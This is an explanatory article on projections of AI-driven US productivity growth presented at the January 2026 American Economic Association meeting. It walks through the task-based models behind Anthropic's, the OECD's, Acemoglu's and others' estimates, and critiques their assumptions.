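# Projections of AI productivity gains at the January 2026 American Economic Association meeting

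## What did the economists say in Philadelphia, and what do their figures measure?

On 3 January 2026, the opening day of the American Economic Association's annual meeting in Philadelphia, two economists estimated how much artificial intelligence could raise US productivity growth over the next ten years. Peter McCrory, head of economics at Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, said that the AI models available at the time could add about 1.8 percentage points a year to the growth of labor productivity, which is output per hour worked. Matthias Schief of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a research and policy body whose members are mostly rich countries, projected 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year, but for a different measure, total factor productivity (TFP), which is the part of output that the amounts of labor and capital used to produce it do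 not explain.

Productivity growth means producing more with the same workers and machines, rather than adding more of them. Over decades, it is the main influence on how fast average living standards can rise. Forecasts of inflation, interest rates and tax revenue also depend partly on it, so a dispute over one percentage point a year has practical consequences for governments and central banks.

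### The two sessions

McCrory spoke in the morning on a panel called "AI and the Economics of Decision-Making: Who's in Charge?". According to the American Economic Association's *2026 ASSA Annual Meeting Program by Day* (2026), the National Association for Business Economics hosted the panel and Andrea Guglielmo of Airbnb moderated it. The other panelists were Chiara Farronato of Harvard Business School, Robert Seamans of New York University, Sonia Jaffe of Microsoft and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia. The panel discussed more than growth. Korinek (2026), in *AI and the Economics of Decision-Making*, described a progression from AI as a calculator to AI that sets its own objectives, and asked whose goals such systems should serve. Jaffe (2026), in *The Effect of AI on Work and Labor*, pointed out that people are often bad at monitoring AI, and sometimes worse at monitoring it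 than at doing the task themselves.

Karen Dynan of Harvard chaired Schief's session, "AI and Productivity: Is This Time Different?", which began at 2:30 that afternoon. The American Economic Association's *AI and Productivity* (2026) lists four papers and four discussants: Timothy DeStefano, Chad Syverson, Bart van Ark and, for the second time that day, Korinek. Schief presented a paper written with two OECD colleagues, Francesco Filippucci and Peter Gal. McCrory and Schief therefore never debated each other, although newspapers set their figures side by side.

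McCrory told the morning panel that applying current AI models to jobs across the whole economy could raise labor productivity growth by an average of about 1.8 percentage points a year for a decade, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Expected to Boost Annual Labor Productivity by 1.8%* (2026). McCrory cautioned that bottlenecks could make the figure too high. In an example from Anthropic's own research, a home inspector can write up a report faster with AI but still has to drive to the house. McCrory also said that better models could make the figure too low, because the calculation assumes AI stays as capable as it was in late 2025. In *Measuring real-world AI usage and assessing its economic implications*, McCrory (2026) called AI's likely effects "large but uncertain" and placed the 1.8 points at the upper end of existing estimates. The chart behind that comparison came from an earlier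 OECD paper by Filippucci, Gal and Schief.

Schief put more weight on how uneven the gains would be. The same newspaper reported that Schief expected large effects in professional and technical services, law, and finance and insurance, and small ones in construction and accommodation. Schief added that these gaps would do little harm to overall growth as long as workers can move between industries. The session abstract gave a range of 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points. The published version, *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026), gives only the upper end in its abstract, as "up to 0.9 percentage points".

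The press coverage misspelled both names, as "Peter McCauley" and "Matthias Schiff". An earlier story, Asia Business Daily's *AI to Boost U.S. Productivity by 0.9% Annually Over Next Decade* (2026), made a more serious error by leaving out the words "total factor" and presenting Schief's range as plain productivity growth. A reader of that version would naturally conclude that the OECD's most optimistic number was half of Anthropic's. The later story restored the missing words, but its subheadings still put the 1.8 and the 0.9 next to each other without converting between the two measures.

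### Labor productivity and total factor productivity

An example shows how the two measures differ. A firm's staff work 1,000 hours a week and produce $100,000 of output, net of materials, so its labor productivity is $100 an hour. The staff receive $60,000 and the owners of the buildings and machines receive $40,000, so the labor share, the fraction of income that goes to workers, is 0.6. The labor share in the US economy is roughly the same.

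Suppose a better way of organizing the work lets the same people with the same machines produce $101,000. Labor productivity and TFP have both gone up by 1%, since neither the hours nor the machines have changed.

Now suppose that working methods stay the same and the owners install 5% more machinery. Economists usually weight each input by its share of income, which is 0.4 for capital here, so output rises by about 0.4 × 5%, or 2%. Labor productivity also rises by 2%, but TFP does not change. Output per worker can rise simply because each worker has more equipment, which is why Anthropic calls the TFP gain the "more primitive" of the two in a footnote in the PDF of its study.

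Economists calculate TFP as a remainder rather than observing it directly. In the appendix to their paper, Filippucci and colleagues define productivity growth as the growth of output minus the growth of a combined index of inputs, and they note that much productivity research is about how to measure those inputs correctly. Labor productivity is simply output divided by labor, and it is the measure that usually makes the news.

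The headlines blurred the difference between percentage points and percent. If a firm's productivity normally grows by 2% a year, a rise of 1.8 percentage points would take its growth rate to 3.8%, while a rise of 1.8 percent would take it only to about 2.04%.

### Why a gain in TFP leads to a larger gain in labor productivity

In practice, a firm that finds a better method will also buy more machines, because each machine now earns more and some purchases that were not worthwhile before now are. In the standard model, firms keep investing until the return on an extra machine falls back to its original level, which happens once capital has grown by the same percentage as output.

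The steps run as follows, with hours of work held constant:

1. TFP rises by 1%, so output rises by 1%.
2. Firms expand their capital by 1% to match. With a weight of 0.4, this adds another 0.4% to output.
3. Capital grows by a further 0.4%, which adds 0.16%, and so on in shrinking rounds.

The sum is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 1.67%. Since 1 − 0.4 is the labor share, the eventual gain in labor productivity equals the gain in TFP divided by the labor share. Of the 1.67%, one percentage point comes from the better method and two thirds of a point from the extra capital.

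The rule assumes that the investment takes place within the period. If factories and data centers take years to build, or if borrowing costs rise because every firm wants to invest at once, the gain in output per hour over ten years will be between 1% and 1.67%.

McCrory's figure comes from Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), which makes this assumption about investment and applies the rule in reverse. Multiplying 1.8 points of labor productivity by a labor share of 0.6 gives 1.08 points of TFP, which the study rounds to 1.1. (The web version gives the share as 0.64 and the PDF as 0.6, but only 0.6 produces 1.08.) Comparing the top of Schief's range with 1.1 instead of 1.8 reduces the gap between the two speakers at that end from 0.9 points to about 0.2. Schief's lower figure is still far below 1.1.

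### A higher level or a faster rate of growth

Both speakers expressed their projections in points per year, but McCrory's figure is a one-time gain spread over the ten years that adoption is supposed to take. The gain is how much more an hour of work would yield if people everywhere used current AI for the tasks on which some already use it. If adoption took twenty years instead, the same gain would come to roughly 0.9 points a year. In either case, the contribution would stop once everyone had adopted the technology, so the figure does not represent a lasting change in the economy's pace.

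Another paper in Schief's session, by Martin Neil Baily of the Brookings Institution and three co-authors, uses the light bulb to illustrate the distinction. They explain in the abstract on the American Economic Association's session page that such an invention raises productivity growth while it spreads, but the effect fades once the market is saturated. Output per hour stays permanently higher but grows no faster than before. Some technologies raise growth for longer, and Baily and his colleagues think generative AI has some of their features. The 1.8 and 0.3 to 0.9 figures do not depend on whether they are right about that.

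An extra 0.3 percentage points of TFP growth a year would leave TFP about 3% higher after a decade than it would otherwise have been, and an extra 0.9 points would leave it about 9% higher. McCrory's 1.8 points a year would raise output per hour by about 20% over the same period, or about 11% in TFP terms.

An economy that produces $100 per hour of work today and grows by 1.8% a year without AI would produce about $120 an hour after ten years. If AI added 1.8 percentage points a year to that growth, it would produce about $142. If growth then returned to 1.8%, the growth rate in year eleven would look normal, but output per hour would remain about a fifth higher indefinitely than it would have been without AI.

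### How the projections compare with past growth

According to Anthropic, US labor productivity has grown by an average of 2.1% a year since 1947 and 1.8% a year since 2019. McCrory's figure would double the rate since 2019. The study's chart of five-year averages shows growth of almost 3% a year in the 1960s and about 1.5% in the last few years.

Anthropic cites data from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco showing that TFP grew by 0.7% a year from 2015 to 2024 and by 1.6% a year from 1995 to 2004, the years of the internet boom. The top of Schief's range, 0.9 points in the most optimistic OECD scenario, would be a big change, returning TFP growth to the 1.6% of the boom years. The bottom of the range, 0.3 points, would raise growth to 1.0%, an increase that would be hard to detect in the statistics for several years. McCrory's TFP figure, 1.1 points, would raise growth to about 1.8%.

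The choice of baseline matters. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts labor productivity growth at about 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 and 2.4% since 2022. An extra 1.8 points would bring growth to 3.1% from the first baseline, close to the US rate in the 1960s, or to 4.2% from the second, well above that rate.

Past growth already includes the effects of earlier technologies, including computers, the internet and the machine learning of the 2010s. Baily and colleagues point out that generative AI will therefore raise the growth rate only if it contributes more than those earlier innovations did. If AI mainly replaces older sources of growth as they fade, it could contribute a full percentage point a year while total growth barely changes. The comparisons above add each projection to a historical average, which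 assumes that everything else continues as before.

### Projections with conditions attached

Each figure is an estimate of how much AI would add per year, on average, over a decade if certain assumptions hold. Neither is a forecast for 2026 or any other single year. An average of 1.8 points could mean no gain for five years, then 3.6 points a year for the next five.

The projections rest on different assumptions. Anthropic assumes that adoption becomes universal within ten years and that neither the models nor people's skill in using them improves. The first assumption is generous and the second is very conservative, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. Anthropic describes the result as an exercise and "not a prediction" of the most likely outcome. The OECD economists give a range that depends mostly on how quickly firms take up AI. In a policy brief on the G7 economies,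 Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) estimate that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to *labor* productivity growth in the countries most exposed to it, across scenarios of slow, medium and fast adoption.

Changing a single condition can change these numbers substantially. Soon after the Philadelphia meeting, Anthropic cut its own estimate roughly in half after accounting for how often Claude fails at the tasks people give it, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*.

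## How do economists turn time saved on tasks into growth for a whole economy?

Both projections start from a task-based model, which treats every job as a set of tasks. A nurse, for example, writes notes, gives injections and talks to relatives, and AI may save a lot of time on the notes but none on the injections. Economists estimate the saving on each task, weight it by how much the economy spends on that task, and add up the results. Filippucci and colleagues adapted their version from a framework that the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu published in 2024, and Anthropic uses the same rule to add up the savings.

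### An economy with three tasks

A simple example is an economy with no machines that uses 100 hours of work a week on three tasks: writing, repairs and driving. Everyone earns the same wage, so each task's share of the hours is also its share of costs. AI then halves the time writing takes and cuts repair time by 10% by helping workers find the right page of the manual faster. Driving takes as long as before.

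| Task | Share of costs | Time saved | Share × time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Repairs | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| Driving | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Whole economy | 100% | | 13% |

The economy can now produce what it produced before in 87 hours instead of 100. If the technology takes ten years to reach everyone, dividing 13% by ten gives about 1.3 percentage points of extra growth a year. (With compounding, 1.2 points would be enough, but the simple division is close.)

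Real economies also use machines and buildings. If wages make up 60% of the cost of each task, and AI saves workers' time but no equipment, the 13% saving in labor cuts total costs by only 7.8%. That is a TFP gain of roughly 0.8 points a year. The calculations below therefore include a labor share.

### Hulten's theorem

The rule for adding up is a version of Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978:

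aggregate gain ≈ (share₁ × gain₁) + (share₂ × gain₂) + … = Σ shareᵢ × gainᵢ

In the formula, each share is a task's share of total costs, and each gain is the proportional improvement on that task. The formula leaves out where the freed hours go, but this hardly matters for small improvements. In a well-functioning market, employers move workers between tasks until an extra hour is worth about the same in each, so a freed hour adds about the same value wherever it is used.

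That reasoning fails for large improvements because the shares change. If writing becomes very cheap, people may want only a little more of it, and each extra hour that moves into repairs will be worth less than the one before. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) extends the theorem to large changes. The answer then depends on features that the simple rule leaves out, including the links between industries and the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task or product can replace another.

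The three-task economy shows how much this can matter. Suppose first that AI saves just 5% of the time spent on writing and nothing elsewhere. The rule gives a gain of 1%. If people use the freed hours to produce more of everything in the old proportions, output rises by 1.01%. If they instead keep spending a fifth of their money on writing as it gets cheaper, output rises by 1.03%, so the difference is negligible.

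Now suppose that AI saves 90% of writing time. The rule gives a gain of 18%. Output rises by 22% if the economy produces more of everything in the old proportions, and by 58% if the spending share stays constant. With fixed proportions, even instant writing could not raise output by more than 25%, because the economy would still need 80 hours for repairs and driving. Aghion, Jones and Jones made this point about AI and growth in general, writing that growth may be limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

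When spending shares are constant, the elasticity is one, and economists put the logarithm of the speedup into the formula instead of the fraction of time saved. Acemoglu uses the fraction, while Anthropic uses the logarithm. Adhikari (2026) argues in *The AI Productivity Gap* that the fraction understates the gain when AI makes a task nine to twelve times faster. This is true if the economy can use nine to twelve times as much of the task. If it needs only slightly more, the fraction is more accurate.

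### Acemoglu's four inputs

Acemoglu, who won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences in 2024, set out the template in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). The calculation multiplies four numbers:

- **Exposure, 20%.** This is the share of GDP that comes from tasks AI could speed up substantially. It comes from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who rated the tasks in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations.
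- **Share profitable to automate within ten years, 23%.** Maja Svanberg and colleagues estimated this for computer vision, meaning software that interprets images. They found that US firms would save money by automating only 23% of the vision tasks that AI could do.
- **Average saving in labor costs, 27%.** Acemoglu averaged two early trials, one that found a gain of 40% in professional writing and one that found 14% in customer support.
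- **Labor share in the exposed tasks, 57%.** AI saves the labor part of a task's cost, not the equipment.

Multiplying 20% by 23% gives 4.6%, the share of the economy that AI would change within the decade. Costs in that share fall by 27% × 57%, or about 15%. Multiplying 4.6% by 15% gives a TFP gain of about 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. The published abstract gives "no more than a 0.66% increase", which implies a slightly lower labor share of 53.5%. Either way, the annual gain is less than a quarter of the low end of Schief's range and about one-fifteenth of McCrory's figure in TFP terms.

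Acemoglu argues that even this may be too high, because the early trials tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn. He considers a task hard to learn when the right decision depends heavily on context and there is no objective measure of success to learn from. A support agent who resets a password knows within seconds whether it worked, but a manager who discontinues a product may wait years for the result and will never see what would have happened otherwise. If AI saves less time on work like the manager's, the average time saved by support agents and writers is too high an estimate for the whole decade.

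The argument is sensible as a warning about extrapolation but weaker as a forecast. The writing trial used an early version of ChatGPT and the customer-support trial used an even older model, so they can show only which tasks were easy for AI at the time.

### What happens when one input changes

The formula multiplies its inputs, so doubling any one of them doubles the result. But some inputs could plausibly change much more than others. Each row of this table uses Acemoglu's numbers except for the changes listed.

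| Change | TFP gain over ten years | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 0.07 |
| Labor share of 60% instead of 57% | 0.7% | 0.07 |
| Saving per task of 40% instead of 27% | 1.0% | 0.10 |
| Profitable share of 50% instead of 23% | 1.5% | 0.15 |
| Exposure of 60% instead of 20% | 2.1% | 0.21 |
| Profitable share of 100% | 3.1% | 0.31 |

The saving per task gets most of the public attention, but raising it has little effect with Acemoglu's other inputs. Even if AI eliminated *all* the labor on every task it reached, the gain would be 0.26 points a year, still below the bottom of Schief's range. The gain stays small because exposure multiplied by profitability comes to less than 5% of the economy, and the linear formula cannot produce a large effect when AI changes so small a share.

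### Aghion and Bunel's reply

Philippe Aghion of the Collège de France and Simon Bunel of the Banque de France responded to Acemoglu within weeks. In *AI and Growth* (2024), they kept his formula and his value for the labor share but replaced the other three inputs.

They used 60% for exposure, from a study that assessed which human abilities AI can match instead of which tasks it can speed up. They used 50% for profitability. They pointed out that the 23% is based on costs at the time of the vision study, so using it assumes that AI will get no cheaper for ten years. Computing costs had been falling by about 22% a year, and at that rate the profitable share in Svanberg's scenarios is near 50% after a decade. They used 40% for the saving per task. This average includes a trial with programmers that Acemoglu had left out as too narrow, and it counts the customer-support gain as 25%, its level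 after workers had used the tool for a few months.

Multiplying 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 gives a gain of 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's figure. Using the lowest defensible value for every input gives 0.07 points a year, and using the highest gives 1.24.

Their case on profitability is strong, since a technology's costs rarely stay the same for a decade. Their exposure figure is more doubtful. They acknowledge that the 60% is a share of tasks, not of GDP, and assume that the two are similar. Combining it with the 40% saving is also a problem, because that saving comes from writing, programming and customer support, which suit language models well. Widening the definition of exposure from 20% to 60% of the economy adds work that AI probably helps with less. If the added tasks saved only 10% of labor costs, the average saving would drop to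 20% and the result to 0.34 points a year.

Aghion and Bunel also estimated AI's effect from historical precedent. European labor productivity growth was 1.3 percentage points a year higher during the electricity wave of the 1920s than before the First World War. In the US, it was 0.8 points higher during the digital wave of 1996–2007 than in the decade before. An AI wave of similar size would add 0.8 to 1.3 points a year. This range is for labor productivity, while the task-based estimate of 0.68 points is for TFP. Dividing 0.68 by a labor share of 0.6 converts it to about 1.1 points of labor productivity growth, which is within the historical range. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the historical method assumes that AI will matter as much as electricity or computers did.

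They considered their task-based figure a possible lower bound because it leaves out AI's contribution to new inventions. But they also worried that a few large firms control the data and computing power that AI needs, and that weak competition could hold growth back.

### A rerun with a much larger gain per task

Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, challenged the profitability figure more directly. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) reports an experiment in which translators completed almost 1,400 tasks with AI help, and running the models cost less than a dollar in total. Computer vision may require cameras and other equipment, but a language model needs almost nothing beyond the computer a worker already has. Merali therefore set the profitable share at 100%. With a saving of 61% per task, to allow for larger future models, the formula gave about 7% over ten years.

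Merali is clearly right about running costs. But firms also pay to connect AI to their systems, train staff and reorganize work around it, and an online experiment doesn't measure those costs. In practice, the 23% also accounts for slow adoption, which the OECD economists forecast separately. Setting it to 100% means assuming that by the end of the decade every firm will use AI on every task where it helps.

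In a second paper, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) tested more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers on tasks from their own professions, such as interpreting a statistical test, revising a financial report or building slides. A task took 26 minutes on average. Merali randomly gave some participants one of thirteen language models and others no AI. Experienced professionals graded the work, and participants earned $15 for an acceptable piece and $30 for a good one.

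Participants with AI earned 81% more base pay per minute, which means they did the work in about 45% less time, and their grades rose from 3.3 to 3.9 out of 7. Each year of progress in the models cut the time by a further 8%. The gains came mostly from analysis and writing. On tasks that required several steps with other software, the effect was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Merali notes that participants had only a chat window with limited tools, so the experiment may understate what AI could do on those tasks.

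Merali put these results into Acemoglu's formula and obtained a gain of about 20% over the decade, or 2 points a year. The step from Acemoglu's 0.07 to 2 looks like the effect of better evidence, but most of it comes from elsewhere:

1. Replacing the 27% saving with the measured 45%, and changing nothing else, gives 0.12 points a year.
2. Dropping the 23% profitability share raises that to 0.51.
3. Assuming five more years of progress at 8% a year brings the saving to 64% and the result to 0.72.
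4. Entering the change as a 175% rise in output per hour, instead of a 64% fall in time, gives 2.0.

The last step converts time saved into extra output per hour. A worker who needs 64% less time can produce 175% more per hour, so the two figures describe the same improvement, but Acemoglu's formula uses the cost saving. Entering 175% assumes that buyers want 2.75 times as many consulting reports and value the last as much as the first. Using the logarithm instead, which assumes constant spending shares, would give about 1.1 percentage points a year.

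One of Merali's choices works in the opposite direction, because the formula describes productivity at the end of the decade but Merali used the models expected after five years. Ten years of progress would raise the 0.72 to 0.86. A fair reading of the experiment is therefore roughly 0.7 to 1.1 points a year if every firm adopts AI, and much less if the 23% is close to right.

The experiment also gave reason to doubt that better models automatically lead to better work. The strongest models, working alone, scored above 6 out of 7 on the analytical tasks. People using those models scored about 4.3, no better than people using weak models, because their edits made good drafts worse.

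### The debate in 2026

Acemoglu's estimate has hardly changed. In February 2026 he gave a podcast interview that MIT Sloan Management Review titled *AI Is Not Improving Productivity*. In June, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* that Acemoglu expected AI to raise TFP by roughly 0.55% over ten years, with about 5% of tasks profitably automated. That is about a sixth below the upper bound he had published. He put the effect on GDP at 1% to 1.5%, which is larger than the TFP gain partly because firms invest more when productivity rises.

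Acemoglu also told Lichtenberg that, whatever the old trials show, automation raises productivity only to the extent that the machine is cheaper or better than the worker it replaces. If a firm saves 2% by switching to AI and then spends most of the savings on integrating it, productivity barely changes, however many tasks the firm automates. He sees more promise in AI that lets people do things they could not do before. The formula leaves out those gains because it counts only savings on existing tasks. For really large gains from automation alone, he said, "we really, really need something close to AGI", or artificial general intelligence, which can do nearly everything people can.

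Acemoglu's estimate of AI's productivity gains is low, but he still considers AI potentially important. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, which Gans (2026) collected in October, Acemoglu agreed that AI is "potentially very important and transformative" and argued that this makes democratic control over it essential.

Other economists who reject the most dramatic forecasts now expect far more growth than Acemoglu does. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) call growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years but consider 4% to 5% a reasonable baseline.

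McCrory gave a single figure in Philadelphia but later co-authored *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, September 2026), which covers a much wider range. It describes a modest, a substantial and an extreme path to 2030. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists the inputs for these scenarios next to Acemoglu's and converts the results to TFP gains of 0.12, 0.51 and 2.10 percentage points a year, respectively. The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's estimate. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030.

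Most of the difference between those two scenarios comes from the share of the economy's work on which people use AI, which rises from 4% in the modest case to 30% in the extreme one. The cost saving when someone uses AI on a task also rises, from about 26% to 55%.

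## How did Anthropic arrive at 1.8 points a year?

Acemoglu's figure for the saving per task came from two early trials. Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory of Anthropic wanted a broader source, and in November 2025 they published a study of 100,000 conversations between Claude and its users, covering everything from legal work to menu planning. Claude read the transcripts and estimated how long each task took with AI and how long it would have taken without it; nobody timed the work. Tamkin and McCrory then applied these estimates to the whole US economy to get 1.8 points a year.

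### From a conversation to a time saving

The conversations came from free and paying users of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. According to McCrory's slides, the sample is from September 2025. TIME called the method "unorthodox" and reported that the researchers extracted the information with Clio, an in-house tool that they say protects users' privacy.

The method has four steps:

1. Claude reads a conversation and estimates how many hours a competent professional would need for the same work without AI. Its instructions are to assume that this person has the right skills, tools and background information.
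2. Claude estimates how many minutes the user spent on the work with AI, including time to type, read the answers, think and check.
3. Anthropic matches the conversation to a task in the O*NET database, such as correcting errors in software, and takes the median of the estimates for each task.
4. The time saving is one minus the time with AI divided by the time without it. If a professional would need an hour and the user took 12 minutes, the saving is 80%.

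Anthropic used medians because some of Claude's estimates were absurd. For example, Claude estimated that certain programming tasks would take a person years. A single estimate like that can badly distort an average but hardly changes a median.

A weakness of the method is that it compares a real user with an imaginary professional. Suppose the owner of a small shop drafts a contract with Claude in 20 minutes, and a lawyer would have needed two hours. If the owner would otherwise have hired the lawyer, AI has saved a lot of paid work. If the owner would have done without a contract, AI has saved none, although the contract may still be worth something. Partly for this reason, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, treated the same ratio as a "soft upper bound" on the real gain when it applied the ratio to its own staff in *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings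 from coding agents* (2026).

### What Claude estimated

The average task would have taken a professional about 1.4 hours without AI, and Claude estimated an average saving of about 80%, which leaves roughly 17 minutes. Anthropic multiplied the unaided time by the average wage in the matching occupation and got about $55 per task, or $39 an hour. The average US wage was $32.66 an hour in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2025), the survey Anthropic used, so people were using Claude for work that pays better than average.

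The size of the tasks varied a lot between occupations. Management tasks would have taken two hours on average and cost $133, while food preparation tasks, such as pricing a menu, would have taken about half an hour or less and cost $8.

The time savings also varied, but most were between 50% and 95%. At the high end, users developed school curricula in 11 minutes, a task Claude estimated would take a professional 4.5 hours. At the low end, Claude estimated a saving of only 20% for checking diagnostic images, probably because experts already do this quickly.

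Anthropic acknowledges that randomized trials have usually found smaller savings. Claude has no information about what happens after a conversation ends, when a user may spend another hour correcting its draft. Anthropic instructed Claude to allow for directly relevant work outside the conversation, but Claude could only guess how much there was.

### From tasks to the whole economy

To add up the savings, Tamkin and McCrory used the version of Hulten's theorem with logarithms. For each task, they took the natural logarithm of the time without AI divided by the time with AI:

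| Task | Time saved | Speedup | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking diagnostic images | 20% | 1.25 times | 0.22 |
| Solving hardware problems | 56% | 2.3 times | 0.82 |
| Interpreting financial data | 80% | 5 times | 1.61 |
| Compiling information from reports | 95% | 20 times | 3.00 |

The logarithm gives a lot of weight to the largest savings. Raising the time saved from 80% to 95% almost doubles the logarithm. An error of a few minutes in Claude's estimate of the time with AI therefore matters most on the tasks where AI seems to help most.

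Each logarithm then needs two weights. One is the share of working time that people in an occupation spend on the task. Claude estimated this as well, by going through the O*NET task list for each occupation and guessing the weekly hours. The other weight is the occupation's share of all US wages, which comes from the government survey. The full formula is:

gain in labor productivity = Σ (occupation's share of wages × task's share of working time × ln(time without AI ÷ time with AI))

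For example, Claude estimated that computer programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code and 15% analyzing and rewriting programs. Suppose that AI saves 80% of the time on both tasks and none on the rest of the job.

1. The logarithm for each of the two tasks is 1.61.
2. The two tasks take up 38% of the week, so the gain for the whole job is 0.38 × 1.61, or about 0.61.
3. The US has 109,870 programmers, who earn $103,640 a year on average. Together they earn about $11.4 billion out of a national total of $10.5 trillion, or 0.11%.
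4. Multiplying 0.61 by 0.11% gives 0.07%. Spread over ten years, programmers add 0.007 percentage points a year to US labor productivity growth.

Anthropic did this for every occupation and arrived at a total of about 0.18, or 1.8 points a year for a decade. (Because 0.18 is a logarithm, output per hour ends up about 20% higher rather than 18%.)

The second step relies on a strong assumption. A gain of 0.61 in logarithms means that programmers produce 84% more per hour. For that to happen, they have to keep spending 38% of the week on the two accelerated tasks and write five times as much code, and the extra code has to be worth having. If they instead did all their tasks in the old proportions, the same work would take 30% less time, so they would produce about 44% more per hour.

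If the typical saving is 80%, a sum of 0.18 requires AI to speed up tasks that account for about 11% of US wages (0.18 ÷ 1.61). That share is about two and a half times Acemoglu's 4.6%, and Anthropic's gain per task, 1.61, is about six times his 27%. The larger gain per task explains most of the difference between the two estimates. About half of that gain comes from using the logarithm, since entering 80% instead of 1.61 would cut the 1.8 points to about 0.9.

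### Which occupations produce the gain

Software developers, whom the government counts separately from programmers, account for 19% of the total. General and operations managers follow with about 6%, then market research and marketing specialists with 5%, customer service representatives with 4% and secondary school teachers with 3%.

Combining these shares with the wage data gives the gain that Anthropic's figures imply for a whole job. Developers earn 2.3% of US wages and contribute 0.034 of the 0.18 total. Dividing 0.034 by 2.3% gives an average logarithm of about 1.5, which means 4.5 times as much output per hour.

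| Occupation | Share of US wages | Share of the AI gain | Implied output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 2.3% | 19% | about 4.5 times as much |
| Market research and marketing specialists | 0.7% | 5% | about 3.5 times as much |
| General and operations managers | 4.6% | 6% | about 1.3 times as much |

The figure for developers looks far too high for the models of September 2025. It covers the entire job, including tasks like supervising other engineers, where Anthropic saw no meaningful use of AI and counted the gain as zero. If developers only doubled their output per hour, the total would still be about 1.6 points a year instead of 1.8, because most of the gain comes from many other occupations that each contribute a little.

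Restaurants, shops, construction and healthcare contribute little to the estimate, mainly because few of their tasks appear in the conversations. These industries employ a lot of people. Home health and personal care aides are the largest occupation in the US, with 4 million workers, more than twice the number of software developers.

The contribution from teachers has a different problem, because the matching step sorts conversations by the kind of work they resemble, whoever the user is. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, found that education made up 15% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025, mostly help with coursework and with preparing teaching materials. A student who gets help with an essay does not shorten a teacher's working day. Appel and colleagues also acknowledge that it is unclear how much lecturing time AI would save when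 a conversation matches the task of giving a lecture.

### How often a task must appear to count

Tamkin and McCrory assumed zero gain for tasks that did not appear in their data, which they describe as conservative. That assumption is conservative on its own, but they also made a generous one, that everyone who does a task that did appear will use AI for all of it.

For privacy reasons, Anthropic analyzes a task only if it appears in at least 15 conversations in the sample. Any task that meets this minimum counts in full. The result therefore depends on the size of the sample, since more tasks reach the minimum in a larger one.

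Appel and colleagues ran into this problem when they repeated the calculation in January 2026 with a million conversations. Keeping the minimum of 15 conversations would have increased the estimate to roughly 5 percentage points a year. They instead raised the minimum to 200 and explained in a note that they chose 200 because it reproduced the earlier result.

So the January report's 1.8 points do not independently confirm the November study's figure. A second calculation in the January report is a little more informative. Appel and colleagues applied the same minimum to a million records from businesses that connect Claude to their own software, and again got 1.8 points. Business use covered fewer tasks but had larger speedups, and these differences roughly cancelled out.

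There is no obviously correct minimum. A task may be rare in Claude's conversations because few people do that job, and leaving it out would then make the estimate too low. But it may also be rare because AI seldom helps with it, and counting it in full would then make the estimate too high. The range from 1.8 to 5 reflects a choice about how to interpret rare tasks, which better time estimates would not settle.

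### What the calculation assumes

Some of the assumptions make the result too high. The best known is universal adoption within ten years. Another, which may matter as much, is that AI saves as much time on every instance of a task as it did in the conversations. People presumably bring Claude the cases where they expect it to help. An accountant might ask it about a standard tax form but handle a messy dispute alone. If AI delivered the estimated savings on only half of the work in each task category, the 1.8 points would drop to 0.9.

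Time spent outside the conversation has a similar effect. An average user takes about 17 minutes over a task that would otherwise take 1.4 hours. If the user then spends another 17 minutes checking and correcting the result, the saving falls from 80% to 60%, the logarithm falls from 1.61 to 0.92, and the estimate for the economy falls to about 1.0 point a year.

The calculation also assumes that workers spend the time they save on more work of equal value. TIME pointed out that they might spend it with their children or doing laundry instead. That would not raise GDP, though it would raise output per hour if they went home early rather than using paid hours.

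Other assumptions make the result too low. Besides freezing AI at its 2025 level, Tamkin and McCrory left out AI's effect on scientific research. They also left out the reorganization of firms, although they note that electricity and computers brought their largest gains when companies changed how they produced things rather than doing old tasks faster.

Anthropic assumes that capital grows along with output, which lets it weight tasks by wages alone. Multiplying the result by the labor share gives the TFP gain of about 1.1 points a year, and dividing by the same share brings it back to 1.8, so only the TFP figure depends on the labor share.

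Both versions of the study use a labor share of 0.6. On the Anthropic web page, the share can look like 0.64, which would give a TFP gain of 1.15 points, but the 4 is a footnote number. According to the footnote, Acemoglu used 0.57 for industries exposed to AI, and Anthropic chose the share for the whole economy because it was close to that figure and simpler.

### Anthropic as both seller and judge

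Anthropic does not present its result as a prediction, but Tamkin and McCrory suggest that the figure could become an approximate lower bound as models improve. They also say that their estimates of time savings probably overstate current effects somewhat. These statements are compatible, but they make it hard to say what would count as evidence against the 1.8-point figure.

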